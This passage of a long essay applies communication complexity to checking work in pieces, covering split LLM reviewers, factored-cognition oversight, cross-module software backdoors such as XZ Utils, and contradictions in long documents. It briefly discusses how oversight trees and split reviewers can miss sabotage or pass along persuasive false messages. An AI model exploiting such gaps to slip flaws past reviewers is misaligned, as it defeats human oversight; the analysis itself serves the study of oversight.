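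If you find neither a protocol nor a reduction, you can say only that the work needed to check the task in pieces lies between the best known lower bound and what the best known protocol requires.

### Proofs of error and ordinary cases

As with the payment lists, a short certificate can prove that two vendor lists clash, but not that there are no clashes. The certificate gives the vendor's number and one of the 45 possible pairs of departments, which together take 20 bits. An assistant that reads every list and reports no clash has therefore not proved that there are none. No single invoice shows that a budget is overspent, but the ten department totals prove it in 300 bits, because each accountant can confirm one of them.

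A certificate is useless if the reviewers can't check it from their own pieces. Suppose an accountant in one department has an invoice from "Acme Ltd" and an accountant in another has one from "ACME Limited". Each can confirm the name on their own invoice, but neither can tell from their own records whether the two names refer to the same firm.

The last step is to ask which inputs will arrive in practice. If ten sets of invoices in a thousand contain a clash, a reviewer who always answers "no clash" is right 99 percent of the time, so the auditor should measure how often the reviewers catch a clash when there is one.

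How much the accountants need to send also depends on how the clashes occur. If each accountant sends ten randomly chosen names out of 100, a vendor on two lists appears in both samples only one time in 100. If they all instead send the vendors whose numbers end in 7, they send about as many names but catch the clash one time in ten. If a careless department typically shares 20 vendors with another, they catch at least one of them this way about 88 percent of the time. A tenth of the communication is then nearly enough, even though the worst case hasn't changed. A dishonest vendor who knows which digit the auditor will pick can avoid numbers ending in that digit.

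### Testing by experiment

Many review tasks can't be stated cleanly in mathematical terms. A tester can still plant errors in some artifacts, split them into pieces for separate reviewers and measure how many errors the reviewers catch, but it is difficult to tell why they miss the others.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, propose a way to separate the causes. In their setup, worker models each read a chunk of a long text and write a report, and a manager model combines the reports. Let S be the score that an answer earns, and y\* the correct answer. Let a be the reports that the workers actually write, and a\* the best reports possible within the permitted format. Let h be the manager's way of combining reports, and h\* the best way available to models of its class. Then

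S(h(a)) / S(y\*) = [S(h\*(a\*)) / S(y\*)] × [S(h(a\*)) / S(h\*(a\*))] × [S(h(a)) / S(h(a\*))]

The left side is the share of the ideal score that the system keeps. On the right are the share that survives the split itself, the share that survives an imperfect manager, and the share that survives the workers' own mistakes. If these are 80, 90 and 75 percent, the system keeps 54 percent. Taking the negative logarithm of each share turns the product into a sum:

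L(system) = L(task) + L(aggregator) + L(model)

The equation is true by definition, because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because it separates terms that look alike from outside. Communication complexity describes only the task term, which depends on how much the workers may write. For the vendor check, this term is zero if each accountant may send 1,400 bits and large if each may send only 50. It also depends on which managers count as available, so considering only weak models can make a task look harder to split than it is.

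Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens, with chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows how two of their models scored when reading the whole input at once and when reading it in chunks of the best size. Scores are accuracies, except for the open questions and the summaries, which are scored by overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, in chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, in chunks |
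|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value for a given key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the Kth largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarize a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Choosing the best of seven chunk sizes after seeing the results slightly inflates the chunked scores, but the gaps on the first two tasks are far too large to be explained by this. On the number task, both models reading in chunks also beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 when it read the whole list.

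The researchers conclude that cross-piece dependency dominated only in the last task, where a model must infer from the dialogue which character's name is missing. The scores in the table don't establish this. The models did badly even when they read the whole script, and splitting it barely lowered their scores. Llama's accuracy did fall from 0.17 with the largest chunks to 0.04 with the smallest, which is some evidence for the conclusion. But that could mean that the clues lie far apart, or only that a chunk of 1,000 tokens contains too little dialogue to identify anybody.

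Xu and colleagues couldn't observe the three losses directly, so they studied them indirectly by varying the chunk size and measuring how far the combined answers departed from those of a single model. When the single model also fails, that comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting the input. Their main models all date from 2024, and a newer model that could identify the character from the whole script would make the comparison much more informative.

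Part of the experiment shows that bad instructions can easily be mistaken for a dependency between pieces. To find the second smallest number in a long list, every worker has to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk. Asking only for the second smallest in each chunk can miss the answer, because the answer might be the smallest number in its chunk. In the experiment, a planner model rewrote the instructions to account for this, and the results were visibly better than with simple handwritten ones. A tester who used only the handwritten instructions might have attributed the worse results to the task itself.

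The paper also gives a general argument that splitting a long enough input does better than giving it all to a single model. The argument assumes that the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to input length, and that each chunk adds at most a fixed loss. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the losses are logarithms, so a fixed loss per chunk shrinks the score by a fixed factor with every chunk. If each of 128 chunks preserves 99 percent of the score, the system ends up with 28 percent.

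To show that splitting the task caused a failure, a tester needs two controls. One reviewer sees everything, and the other knows where to look and sees only the passages that together contain the error. In the invoice example, the second reviewer would get the two invoices from Acme and be asked whether they come from the same vendor.

If even this reviewer fails, the problem is judgement, and no way of dividing the work will fix it. If this reviewer succeeds but the one who reads all 1,000 invoices fails, the problem is finding the relevant details in a long input. The split is the most likely cause only when both reviewers find the clash and the ten accountants still miss it. Even then, the tester should try longer messages and better instructions. If accuracy rises as the message limit grows from 100 bits to 1,400, the messages were too short. If accuracy stays low even when the accountants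 can forward their whole piles, the problem is probably with whoever combines the messages.

An experiment of this kind can show that a protocol works well enough on the inputs tested, but it can't prove a lower bound, because an untested protocol might succeed where the tested one failed.

### What lower bounds prove about oversight in general

People who study factored cognition disagree about how much it matters that some checks are provably hard to split. Sceptics argue that a general scheme for supervising AI must handle every subtask of a hard problem, so it fails if even one necessary subtask can't be split without losing a crucial consideration.

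On this view, assembly lines are not a counterexample, because nobody doubts that some problems can be divided. Large companies are also weak evidence. A hundred people get more done in a month than one person partly because they work a hundred times the hours, and companies may grow large only where the work divides easily. Better evidence would be a group that solved a hard problem without any member doing a large part of it.

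The sceptics' logic is sound, but a lower bound supports it only under two conditions. The necessary subtask must contain the hard function at a size that requires more communication than the messages can carry, and it must be too large for one reviewer to read. The vendor check meets neither condition. Nine accountants sending their lists to the tenth would send only 12,600 bits, about half as much as a 500-word summary, and one person could read the vendor names on all 1,000 invoices in a day. A scheme could split most of its work and give the occasional indivisible subtask to one reviewer, provided that reviewer can read all of it.

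Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a general reason to expect few tasks to be hard to check in pieces. Simon argued that complex systems, whether living, social or man-made, tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He gave the example of a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature, while the rooms still differ from one another. Over a longer time the rooms do affect each other, but only through their average temperatures. Short messages about the parts of such a system can therefore convey much about the whole, since one number per room is enough to predict how the building will warm or cool.

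But near-decomposability describes how a system usually behaves, and oversight is mostly about the exceptions. The Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors and shutdown code interacted only weakly, through one brief signal, and that signal probably destroyed the spacecraft. A report that averaged over each component's behaviour would have left the signal out. Simon's argument therefore makes it plausible that few details of one piece matter to another, but those details aren't necessarily easy to identify in advance.

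Some direct evidence comes from an experiment with people. Between September and November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes with a shared notes document and the code so far, then handed over to someone new to the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

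On one problem, a chain of 41 people failed, probably because none of them fixed a single wrong line of code. To recognise the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. Players sometimes inherited ten pages of notes with no clear next step. One participant recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

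The result, four out of 40, is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks. The volunteers put in 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Ought ran no careful comparison with people working alone, and its players had little practice. The experiment also limited players' time but let them read all the notes and code. The failures therefore show that a handover can fail even when everything is written down, but not that the necessary information wouldn't fit into short messages.

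Defenders of factored cognition add that small experiments of this kind provide little evidence about the schemes they have in mind, which use very large trees of workers and software that helps divide the tasks and reuses earlier answers. They point out that Ought chose ambitious tasks because success would have been informative, and that Ought never meant failure to settle the matter. This is fair, but it leaves unclear which experiment with people could count against the idea.

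Lower bounds are useful here because they hold for trees of any size. They give the minimum communication a check needs, but not whether a particular tree can supply it. A large tree may be able to, since a thousand workers can send a million bits at a thousand bits each.

A larger tree could also make matters worse. A worker far from the top might answer with an urgent, persuasive message that has little to do with the question, and others who find it convincing will pass it up whether or not it is true. The more workers there are, the more such messages could reach the top. This can happen even if everyone means well. No bound on communication captures this problem, because even a short message can be wrong.

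Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to draw practical advice from a lower bound. In his model, N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, have to agree on M objectives. They agree when, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same value for each objective, to within a tolerance ε. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, but they start from different beliefs. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs on the order of

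M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. With 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of one in a thousand, that is around 100,000 bits, leaving aside the constant factor. An earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), proves the bound with a scaled sum as the hard function, which costs each pair of agents only about log(1/ε) bits. Each single agreement is therefore cheap, like the accountants' grand total, and the cost comes from the number of objectives and pairs. The bound doesn't identify any check that resists splitting.

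Nayebi concludes that people should align AI systems to a short list of objectives rather than to all human values. He also shows that when agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and those beliefs differ by only a small amount ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin to talk. A disagreement about a one-in-a-million event can therefore take about a million samples. From this he argues that oversight should concentrate on the situations where errors would be most dangerous instead of covering everything evenly. Auditors do much the same when they check every large invoice and only a sample of the small ones. The advice is sensible, but the theorems establish only that hard cases exist, not that human values are among them.

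Nayebi notes in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, his plain-language summary of the work, that the factor N² matters less in practice because AI systems need to agree with people rather than with one another. A reader objected that a model might learn almost everything about human values from its training text, so people would only have to send it a short pointer to what it already knows. Nayebi answered that the bound applies wherever the bits are supplied. The reader replied that some bits are much easier to supply than others, and that 30 trillion tokens of training text already contain about 10^15 bits.

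In Yao's model, the parties don't have to communicate anything they knew before they received their inputs, so a shared list of approved vendors shortens the accountants' messages. A reviewer model can likewise learn from training what invoices usually look like and which vendors exist, but not which of those vendors billed another department this month.

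## Reviewing code for backdoors spread across modules

A backdoor is a hidden way past a program's protections that somebody added on purpose. Large programs consist of modules, which people write and change separately, and a backdoor can have parts in several of them. Most research on code review concerns vulnerabilities, which can also span modules. These are flaws that an attacker could exploit but that programmers usually introduced by accident.

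*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental flaw in libgit2, a library for managing versions of files. One function reads a packet from the network. If the packet is empty, the function reports success but returns no packet. A function in another file calls it and, after a report of success, uses the packet without checking that there is one. Someone who reads only the first file can't tell whether returning no packet is a mistake, because the callers might check for that, and someone who reads only the second can't tell that the packet might be missing.

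### How people divide the review

In most projects, a programmer submits a change and a reviewer reads the modified lines. This hides dependencies between new and old code, and between changes submitted months apart. If one change had added libgit2's treatment of empty packets and another had added the caller that failed to account for it, each reviewer would have seen half of the flaw.

Projects still have a good reason to review code one change at a time. Distefano and colleagues (2019) report in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that when Facebook first ran Infer, its automatic bug finder, on an entire app every night and assigned the results to developers, the developers fixed almost none of the 20 to 30 bugs assigned. When Infer instead commented on each change during its review, with the same rate of false alarms, they fixed over 70 percent.

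A reviewer who reads one file at a time can miss flaws that depend on code in other files, as in libgit2. The reviewer can instead follow the call graph, a map of which functions call which, and read each function together with its callers or the functions it calls. That would put both halves of the libgit2 flaw in the same piece. But one step along the map isn't always enough. Infer found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where the missing value came from several calls further down. The full trace of the error had 61 steps. The call graph also leaves out links between functions that affect each other without a call, for example through a shared setting or a database.

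An AI agent can instead search the whole project and choose which files to open, so the code needs no fixed division, but the agent can still read only a limited amount. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 24 projects and modules, including Keycloak, a login system with six million lines. Codex took in at most six million tokens on any of them, which is about one token per line even if that maximum was on Keycloak. An agent like this will miss a dependency between files if nothing in the files it has opened leads it to open the others involved.

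### What procedure summaries can settle

Two reviewers who each read only one of the files can catch the libgit2 flaw if one tells the other, "This function can report success without returning a packet." Static analysers, programs that examine code without running it, can produce such statements automatically. An analyser stores a summary of what each procedure (a function or similar block of code) does, then uses that summary wherever the procedure is called instead of reading the procedure again.

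A summary can be short because it covers only one kind of property. For example, to find places where an attacker's text reaches a sensitive operation, an analyser records that a function returns untrusted text if its input contained untrusted text. The analyser can ignore the text's content.

In *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (1995), Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv proved a limit on the size of such summaries. Suppose an analyser tracks which of 20 variables may contain untrusted text. For each procedure, it makes a grid with a row for each variable at the start and a column for each variable at the end. If the procedure copies the customer's name into the page title, the analyser marks the entry in the name's row and the title's column. An extra row covers variables that may be untrusted at the end whichever variables were untrusted at the start, for instance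 because the procedure fills them from the network. A matching extra column makes grids easier to combine. The grid therefore has 21 × 21 = 441 entries, however long the procedure is. In general, D tracked facts need at most (D + 1)² entries.

When two procedures run one after the other, the analyser combines their grids into one. It marks an entry in the combined grid if some variable links the entry's row in the first grid to its column in the second. The combined grid is still 21 by 21, so the summary of a chain of a thousand procedures is no larger than the summary of one.

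This looks too good, since 20 variables that may each be trusted or untrusted have about a million combinations, and a procedure could treat every combination differently. The grid works only for procedures that satisfy a condition called distributivity:

f(A ∪ B) = f(A) ∪ f(B)

Here A and B are sets of variables that may be untrusted at the start, and f gives the set that may be untrusted at the end. The condition means that each untrusted variable affects the result independently of the others. For example, when a procedure adds a price and a tax, the total may be untrusted if either of them is. An analyser can therefore compute the effect of each variable alone and combine these results to get the effect of any set of variables.

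The method also distinguishes between callers of the same procedure. Without this distinction, an analysis could wrongly report that untrusted text passed in by one caller returns to another. Reps and colleagues avoid this by counting only paths on which a procedure returns to the place that called it. In their tests on C programs with 70 to 142 tracked facts, this made the analysis at most 3.4 times slower. A grid for 142 facts has 20,449 entries, which at one bit each would still fit into a 500-word message.

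Facebook has used procedure summaries at very large scale. Its analyser Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws in more than 100 million lines of code, and Distefano and colleagues report that it analyses all of them in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server. Infer checks a change in about 15 minutes on average, because changing one procedure doesn't require reanalysing all the others. Between 2014 and 2019, developers resolved over 100,000 issues that Infer had flagged.

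Many of these flaws would have escaped a reviewer who saw one procedure at a time. When the team looked at bug fixes in 2017, more than half of those for missing values, security issues and data races involved several procedures. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. Each part may be correct by itself, but a list of what memory each part uses and when is enough to find the conflict. Facebook's tool for this led to over 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. Its developers had wanted to prove that programs were free of races, but gave that up to deliver a fast tool that engineers could use.

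The number of flaws such tools miss is harder to establish. Zoncolan detected 43 percent of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or reports from outside researchers, and the team knew of only about 11 flaws that the tool should have caught but didn't. That count includes only flaws that people found another way and that belong to a category Zoncolan looks for. Facebook warns in *Zoncolan* (2019) that the tool "cannot find every possible issue".

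### When combinations matter

Suppose a program is unsafe only if debug mode and remote access are both on. One branch of the code switches on debug mode, another switches on remote access, and the program never runs both branches. After the branches meet again, the grid shows that each setting may be on, but not whether both can be on together. The analyser must therefore either raise a false alarm or risk missing a real danger.

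If the analyst knows that this pair matters, the analyser can track "both are on" as a twenty-first fact, which only enlarges the grid from 441 entries to 484. Tracking every pair among 20 flags would take 190 more facts and a grid of about 44,500 entries. But if any combination of the 20 flags might matter, there are 2^20, or just over a million, combinations. Analysers avoid this growth by keeping few disjunctions, which are statements of the form "either this combination holds or that one does". Distefano and colleagues mention "limiting or avoiding disjunctions" as a way to contain the work of analysing a procedure.

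Even when a table of flag combinations has a million rows, two reviewers may need to exchange far fewer than a million bits. If the reviewer reading the calling code knows which flags are on, they can send the 20 settings and get back one bit, "safe" or "unsafe". This is the index problem again, which is easy when the reviewer who knows the index sends it first. The reviewer reading the procedure could also send the code itself. A procedure of 1,000 lines with 40 characters each takes 320,000 bits, which is too few to encode an arbitrary verdict for each of a million combinations.

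Proving a lower bound requires a reduction, which can be built from a permissions system. Suppose a company's software offers n operations, such as issuing refunds or exporting customer records. One module sets who may perform each operation, and another specifies which operations need a second person's approval. The company allows an operation to be open to all staff if it needs approval, or exempt from approval if only administrators can perform it. The system is unsafe only if some operation is both open to all staff and exempt from approval.

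Suppose Alice and Bob each have a set of operations. Alice writes an access module that opens exactly the operations in her set to all staff, and Bob writes an approval module that exempts exactly the operations in his set from approval. Neither needs to see the other's set. The finished system is unsafe exactly when the sets overlap, so any protocol that always lets two reviewers tell whether it is safe also solves disjointness. The reviewers must therefore exchange on the order of n bits, even if they use randomness.

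This proves that the check is hard relative to the number of operations, which may be tiny compared with the size of the code. If there are 300 operations, the reader of the access module can send the complete list in 300 bits, or about 38 characters, and a 500-word summary has room for 80 such lists. The bound is an obstacle only when there are tens of thousands of independent settings. A system that controls access separately for 1,000 accounts and 1,000 files has a million settings, but administrators usually choose them by applying a few rules, in which case the reader can send the rules instead.

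The reduction also assumes that each reviewer knows exactly what their module relaxes. Yao's model doesn't count the work of finding this out, which may be most of the job in real code because a module can open an operation as a side effect of something else.

A real reviewer also might not know to report permissions, just as the reader of the Mars lander's leg documentation couldn't know which sentence mattered. Static analysers avoid this problem because their designers choose the properties in advance. A flaw in a property nobody chose won't appear in any summary, even if one bit would have been enough to reveal it.

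### Does ordinary code contain inner products?

The inner product is harder than disjointness because partial checks don't help and neither answer has a short certificate. For code to have this structure, one module would need many independent switches, another would need a matching switch for each, and the result would have to flip for every pair in which both switches were on. The 1,000-stage photograph program had this structure, but few real programs do.

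Some ordinary code does compute inner products. Error-correcting codes, for example, take the parity of selected bits to detect damaged data. But a reviewer of such code checks whether it follows its specification, and can usually do this by reading the two together, without having to predict the parity of data that somebody else holds.

Common vulnerabilities have a simpler structure. Li and colleagues tested tools on eight types, including those where an attacker can insert commands, the program uses memory after releasing it, or the program never closes a file. In each type, the flaw exists if the program can take at least one bad path. Unlike a second flip, a second bad path doesn't cancel the first. A bad path, such as the 61-step trace in OpenSSL, is also a certificate, because each reviewer can confirm the steps in their own piece.

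An accidental flaw with the structure of an inner product would probably not survive long. If the switches were set roughly at random, the result would be wrong about half the time, and users or testers would soon notice.

### Does seeing more code help?

If many vulnerabilities depend on other functions, a reviewer who also sees those functions should find more vulnerabilities. Lira and colleagues tested this with four of the cheaper language models on 509 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python from ReposVul, a public collection. They gave each model the vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it, and asked whether it was vulnerable. The table shows the share of vulnerable functions each model recognised.

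| Model | Function alone | With functions it calls | With its callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.7% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 54.0% | 69.2% |

The columns cover different numbers of functions because the researchers couldn't find callers or called functions for all of them. But the declines also appear when each model's results with and without the additional code are compared on the same functions. GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 74 to 54 percent when it also saw the functions that the vulnerable one calls, and GPT-5 Mini fell from 88 to 77 percent when it also saw the callers. The additional code made no statistically significant difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In C, the additional code roughly doubled the length of the prompts.

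These results don't show that reviewers can ignore the rest of the program. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100 percent. The extra code may have made some models less likely to call any function vulnerable. That would lower their scores here, but it might have reduced false alarms in a test that included sound functions.

The flaws probably didn't depend much on other functions. Lira and colleagues selected vulnerable functions and then searched for related ones, but the filter they describe doesn't require the flaw to involve both. A team member also graded the models' explanations for 251 functions that the models had seen alone. Full marks required naming the right type of flaw, its location and its cause, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got them in 94 percent of cases. A model can't do that from one function if the cause lies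 in another, unless it memorized the flaw from public reports in its training data, which the researchers couldn't rule out.

### Searching whole projects

Li and colleagues gave their tools the harder task of finding vulnerabilities in entire projects. They compared two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with five specialised tools based on language models and four traditional analysers. One part of the test used 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. In the other, the tools searched the 24 current projects and modules, and the researchers estimated what share of the warnings were false. The table shows the results for the two agents and for CodeQL, a traditional analyser that lets people search code like a database.

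| Tool | Known flaws found, C/C++ | Known flaws found, Java | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60% | 64% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 14% | 86% | 77% |

In the current projects, Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 35 were judged real. Claude Code gave 131, of which 28 were judged real. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these projects contain, so Codex's low rate of false warnings doesn't show that it found most of them.

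The researchers used Codex itself to judge whether warnings were real, which might have favoured it, but people checked 621 of its judgements and agreed with 94 percent. They checked up to five real and five false warnings for each tool on each project, which should have covered nearly all of Codex's 44 warnings. Both agents now use newer models, so the detection rates probably understate what current agents can do.

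How a tool divides the work greatly affects how many flaws it finds. RepoAudit, one of the specialised tools, starts from fixed points in the code and follows the calls, asking a language model about each path. With GPT-5.4, it found two of the 110 flaws in C and C++, while Codex, which used the same model but could freely search and open files, found 66.

The agents missed many flaws because they didn't know the names of a few functions. A common flaw is a memory leak, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. To find one, a reviewer has to know which functions reserve memory, and many projects have their own. In one case, both agents searched a file of more than 17,000 lines and missed a leak because they didn't recognise the project's own function for reserving memory. Li and colleagues then gave four tools a complete list of the functions that reserve and release memory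 in each project. The table shows how many of 50 known leaks each tool found.

| Tool | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |

A list of function names is a short message, so these leaks weren't hard to find in the sense of communication complexity. The tools lacked a small amount of information and a way to locate it. A real reviewer would rarely have a complete list, so the gains in practice would be smaller. Even with the list, CodeQL and RepoAudit missed about half of the leaks because of faults in how they followed the code.

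Some failures did not involve distant code. Claude Code missed a memory leak in the image program ImageMagick because it relied on a line further down in the same function that releases the memory. On the faulty path, the function returns before reaching that line.

Dependencies between distant pieces of code also cause false alarms, since the code that makes something safe may be far away. For example, Claude Code reported a leak in a function that can stop without releasing its memory, but the function's caller releases it. The researchers sorted 5,896 false warnings by their main cause and attributed 15 percent to missing context from other functions, files or modules. In 63 percent, the tool had misjudged the role of some piece of code, for instance by treating a harmless operation as dangerous. The researchers checked for that mistake first and counted warnings with both faults only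 under it, so the 15 percent may be too low. Missing context was the main cause of 36 percent of CodeQL's false warnings, 19 percent of Claude Code's and none of the nine from Codex.

The vulnerabilities that agents missed tended to be in larger source files. Specialised tools that worked from a compact map of the possible paths through a function didn't have this problem. One of them, INFERROI, found 66 percent of the cases where Java programs failed to close a file or other resource, but 96 percent of its warnings in current projects were false.

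### From accidents to backdoors

All these figures concern known vulnerabilities, nearly all of which were presumably accidents. Accidental flaws tend to repeat, so people can write rules to detect them. Facebook's engineers began designing Zoncolan by reviewing a list of past severe bugs and asking how an analyser could have caught each one. A person who plants a backdoor has no reason to repeat an old mistake. Tools that find 60 or 80 percent of known accidental flaws may therefore find far fewer backdoors, and we can't estimate how many from the known flaws.

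The difference between accidental bugs and sabotage also affects how much weight a lower bound deserves. A worst-case bound may matter little for accidents if the hard cases almost never arise by chance, but a saboteur can choose a hard case deliberately. The saboteur also has to make the backdoor work, though, and each additional part it depends on could fail or attract attention.

Researchers can plant flaws themselves, but planted flaws aren't necessarily like backdoors. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert one, three, five or nine common vulnerabilities into single files of up to 10,000 tokens. They then asked five older models to list the types of flaw in each file. The best performer overall, Llama 3.3 70B, identified 94 percent of the flaws in C files with one flaw but only 46 percent in files with nine. This suggests that a reviewer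 that has found some flaws shouldn't be trusted to have found them all. The numbers should be treated with caution because one model's results for Python are identical to its results for C. Each flaw also lay within a single file, so the experiment doesn't test whether models can connect distant parts.

The best-known recent backdoor had distant parts. In March 2024, software developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of tools and a library for compressing data that many Linux systems include. It affected SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux computer remotely. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suspected that it allowed some form of unauthorised access. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the affected versions came out in late February and on 9 March. Freund noted that few Linux distributions had adopted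 them yet, and that those that had mostly used them in pre-release versions.

Most of the backdoor's code was disguised as two test data files in the project's public repository, where developers keep and review the source code. The instruction that activated those files was only in the release archives, the packages that distributions download to build the software. Someone reviewing the repository would have seen two unreadable test files and nothing that activated them, and a reader of the archive's build instructions would have had to ask why they involved test data.

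Another piece was SSH, which doesn't use the XZ library directly. Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that manages services on many Linux systems, and systemd's library depends on XZ. A reviewer of the original SSH code would have had no reason to look at a compression library, and the call graph of any one project wouldn't have shown the connection.

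Reviewers wouldn't have needed long messages to expose the backdoor. Checking whether the archive matches the repository is an equality problem, which they could have solved by comparing short fingerprints. A mismatch alone wouldn't have been suspicious, because release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, but a reviewer could then have read the lines that differed. Freund also noticed that no test used the two test files in the first affected version. One reviewer could have reported the extra build instruction and another the unused files, in a sentence each. The backdoor was hard to catch because nobody had a reason to put these facts together.

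Trust in the author made this even less likely. The person who added the files had permission to change the project. Freund thought this person either was directly involved or had lost control of their computer. He considered the second less likely because the person had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

Freund found the backdoor from the behavior of the running system. SSH logins were using a lot of processing power, and a tool for checking memory use was reporting errors. In his measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to XZ itself. Running the software had brought together the test files, the build instruction and the modified SSH program, which no reviewer had read together. But running it didn't always reveal the backdoor, which stayed inactive under some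 conditions in which an investigator might examine the program.

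## Checking a long document for contradictions

To find two statements in a contract or safety manual that can't both be true, or two instructions that nobody can follow together, a reader has to compare passages that may be 200 pages apart. Nobody can expose these flaws by running the document, the way Freund exposed the XZ backdoor by running software.

Reviewers of separate chapters have to tell each other more to find some kinds of contradiction than others. The table matches four kinds with functions from communication complexity.

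| Contradiction | Example | Function | What reviewers send |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity with two values | One clause of a contract gives the buyer 30 days to pay, and another gives 45 | Equality | The number, or a fingerprint of a long list of numbers |
| A total that doesn't add up | Regional sales in a financial report come to $41 million, but the summary gives $43 million | Sum | One subtotal each |
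| A clash between two sets of statements | A safety manual lists valve 12 among the valves to keep open in a fire and among those to close | Disjointness | In the worst case, one bit for every valve |
| An impossible timeline or chain of definitions | In a contract, delivery follows inspection, inspection follows payment, and payment follows delivery | Pointer chasing | One reference per step, if they take turns |

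Fingerprints work for repeated quantities only if both chapters give the same quantities in a known order. If each chapter gives 500 figures and only some appear in both, the reviewers don't know which figures to compare, and the check becomes as hard as disjointness. The delivery contract is difficult to check because any two of its three clauses are compatible, but all three together are impossible to carry out.

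### Counting the pairs

Suppose a report makes 1,000 statements, which form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Ten reviewers each read a separate chunk of 100 statements without communicating. Each can compare 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so together they cover 49,500 pairs, or 9.9 percent. If a contradiction needs three statements, as in the delivery contract, the ten chunks contain about 1 percent of the possible groups of three.

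The reviewers could cover every pair of statements without exchanging messages if each combination of two chunks had its own reviewer. That would take 45 reviewers with 200 statements each, who together would read the report nine times. They would still cover only 28 percent of combinations of three statements.

These counts aren't lower bounds on communication, since ten subtotals are enough to check a total that depends on all 1,000 statements. The counts also treat every pair as equally likely to clash, although writers might contradict nearby passages more often than distant ones. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between contradictory passages in long stories written by language models. On average, contradictions about geography were 31 percent of the story's length apart, and contradictions about dates and times 30 percent, only slightly closer than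 the 33 percent expected for two passages chosen at random. For sudden changes of narrator, the average distance was 5 percent. Dividing a story into ten chunks always separates two passages that are 30 percent apart, but separates two that are 5 percent apart only about half the time.

### A lower bound from a shipping report

A reduction from disjointness proves that some contradictions are hard to find when a document is checked in pieces. Alice and Bob each hold a set of numbers between 1 and n. Alice writes the first half of a shipping report, writing "Item i was shipped" for every number i in her set. Bob writes the second half, writing "Item i was never shipped" for every number i in his. Neither mentions any other item or needs to see the other's set.

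If Alice holds 1, 3 and 4 and Bob holds 2 and 5, the report is consistent. If Bob also holds 4, the report lists item 4 as both shipped and never shipped. In general, the report contains a contradiction exactly when some number is in both sets. So, as with the vendor and permissions checks, two reviewers who each have half the report must exchange as many bits as disjointness requires, which is n without randomness and on the order of n with it.

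The check is hard because each half leaves out some items and the reviewer of the other half doesn't know which. If both halves gave the status of every item, the report would be consistent exactly when the two lists were equal, and comparing 20-bit fingerprints of the lists would almost certainly reveal any difference. A company can make its reports much easier to check by asking for complete tables instead of scattered remarks.

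The reduction assumes that any combination of shipped and unshipped items is possible. If the company has 10,000 items in 50 orders and always ships an order as a whole, the first reviewer needs to send only 50 bits. If it ships items strictly in numerical order, the first reviewer can send the highest item number listed as shipped, which takes 14 bits, and the second can check that neither that number nor any lower one is listed as unshipped.

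Even with independent items, the bound isn't much of an obstacle for a single document. A 200-page report with 300 words per page can hold about 12,000 five-word sentences. At one item per sentence, recording one bit for each item would use half of the 24,000 bits in a 500-word summary. But an ordinary summary of the first half, such as "most items were shipped on time", would be useless for this check.

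### Sorting statements by subject

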